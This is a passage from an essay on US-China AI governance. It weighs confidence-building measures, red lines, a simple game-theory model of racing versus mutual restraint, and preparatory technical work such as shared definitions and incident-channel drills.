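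Confidence-building between militaries addresses a different danger. Its supporters can point out that the CSCE's military commitments were its best kept, and governments at least control their own forces. Triolo would go further and have the two governments define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this too ambitious for the next phase. But a crisis could come before the two governments trust each other, and NATO insisted on inspection in 1986 because trust was lacking. Even a complete set of alerts and red lines would leave companies free to build ever more capable systems.

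Other writers want limits on development itself. McGuire hopes for safety agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI and modest ones on America's, but Beijing is unlikely to accept that imbalance. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Whether they are right depends on what each government thinks it would gain by racing and how confident it is that the other will hold back.

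Suppose, for illustration, that each of two rival governments values mutual restraint at 10, racing while its rival holds back at 8, a race between both at 4, and holding back while its rival races at 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), so holding back is better only if p is above two-thirds. Both governments would prefer mutual restraint, yet each would race if it thought the other had only a 50% chance of holding back. Notice and inspection could raise p. But if a government values racing while its rival holds back at 12 instead of 8, it will race whatever p is.

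Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests that he is in the second position. Evidence that a winner might lose control of its own systems could change his mind, though inspectors could not. The UN's scientific panel and the technical exchanges might help provide that evidence, and so contribute more to limits than another declaration would. If he changed his mind, limits could follow quickly, as the missile treaty did in 1987.

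Recent events support people who doubt that talks restrain anyone. In one week of November, the United States tightened its chip restrictions, opposed global rules and described a pledge on military AI that nobody has explained. At the end of that week, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. A dialogue can also let both governments look responsible while they race each other.

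It helps to look for early signs that a slow forum is working, because the usual defense, that the CSCE also looked useless for ten years, would excuse any failing forum for a decade. Within nine months of the Final Act, the KGB was worried and dissidents had organized around the agreement. A comparable sign for AI would be an official complaining that the September agreement is getting in the way, an engineer quoting it to an employer, or both governments testing the incident channel in a drill. If nothing like this has happened by the end of 2027, the doubters will probably be right about this forum.

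### What could be ready in time

A slow forum can prepare for a decision that its members are not yet willing to make. In 1990, negotiators saved time on the Charter of Paris by starting from the Helsinki Final Act. If a serious accident made American and Chinese leaders want limits on AI, their negotiators would reach agreement sooner if they had already settled what counts as a frontier model and how to measure a training run. At Epoch AI's estimated doubling time of nine months, an agreement reached 27 months sooner would come three doublings earlier.

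Contacts are useful for the same reason. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024 to share research and testing methods, did not include China, so the specialists who would have to check a future agreement have had few official occasions to meet. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that both countries send technical experts along with senior officials, to avoid a repeat of Geneva. Officials could also practice on material that is no longer sensitive, for example by testing an old model together, writing a sample notice for a training run that finished years ago, or sending a mock alert through the incident channel and timing the response. Such exercises would reveal missing definitions and wrong telephone numbers before they caused problems.

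The forum could also publish a text with promises specific enough to quote. The text would have to be short and fairly dull for two suspicious governments to accept it. Critics could more easily hold a government to a promise to report certain incidents within a set number of days than to a general statement about humanity.

A slow-working forum will not stop a training run that a company has planned for next year. Talks like the current ones are also unlikely to produce inspections within two or three years, since the governments have not yet published even the rules for an alert. People who expect dangerous systems that soon should look first to national laws, government orders and agreements among the few companies able to build them. An international forum could later help extend those limits to other countries if its members kept meeting in the meantime.
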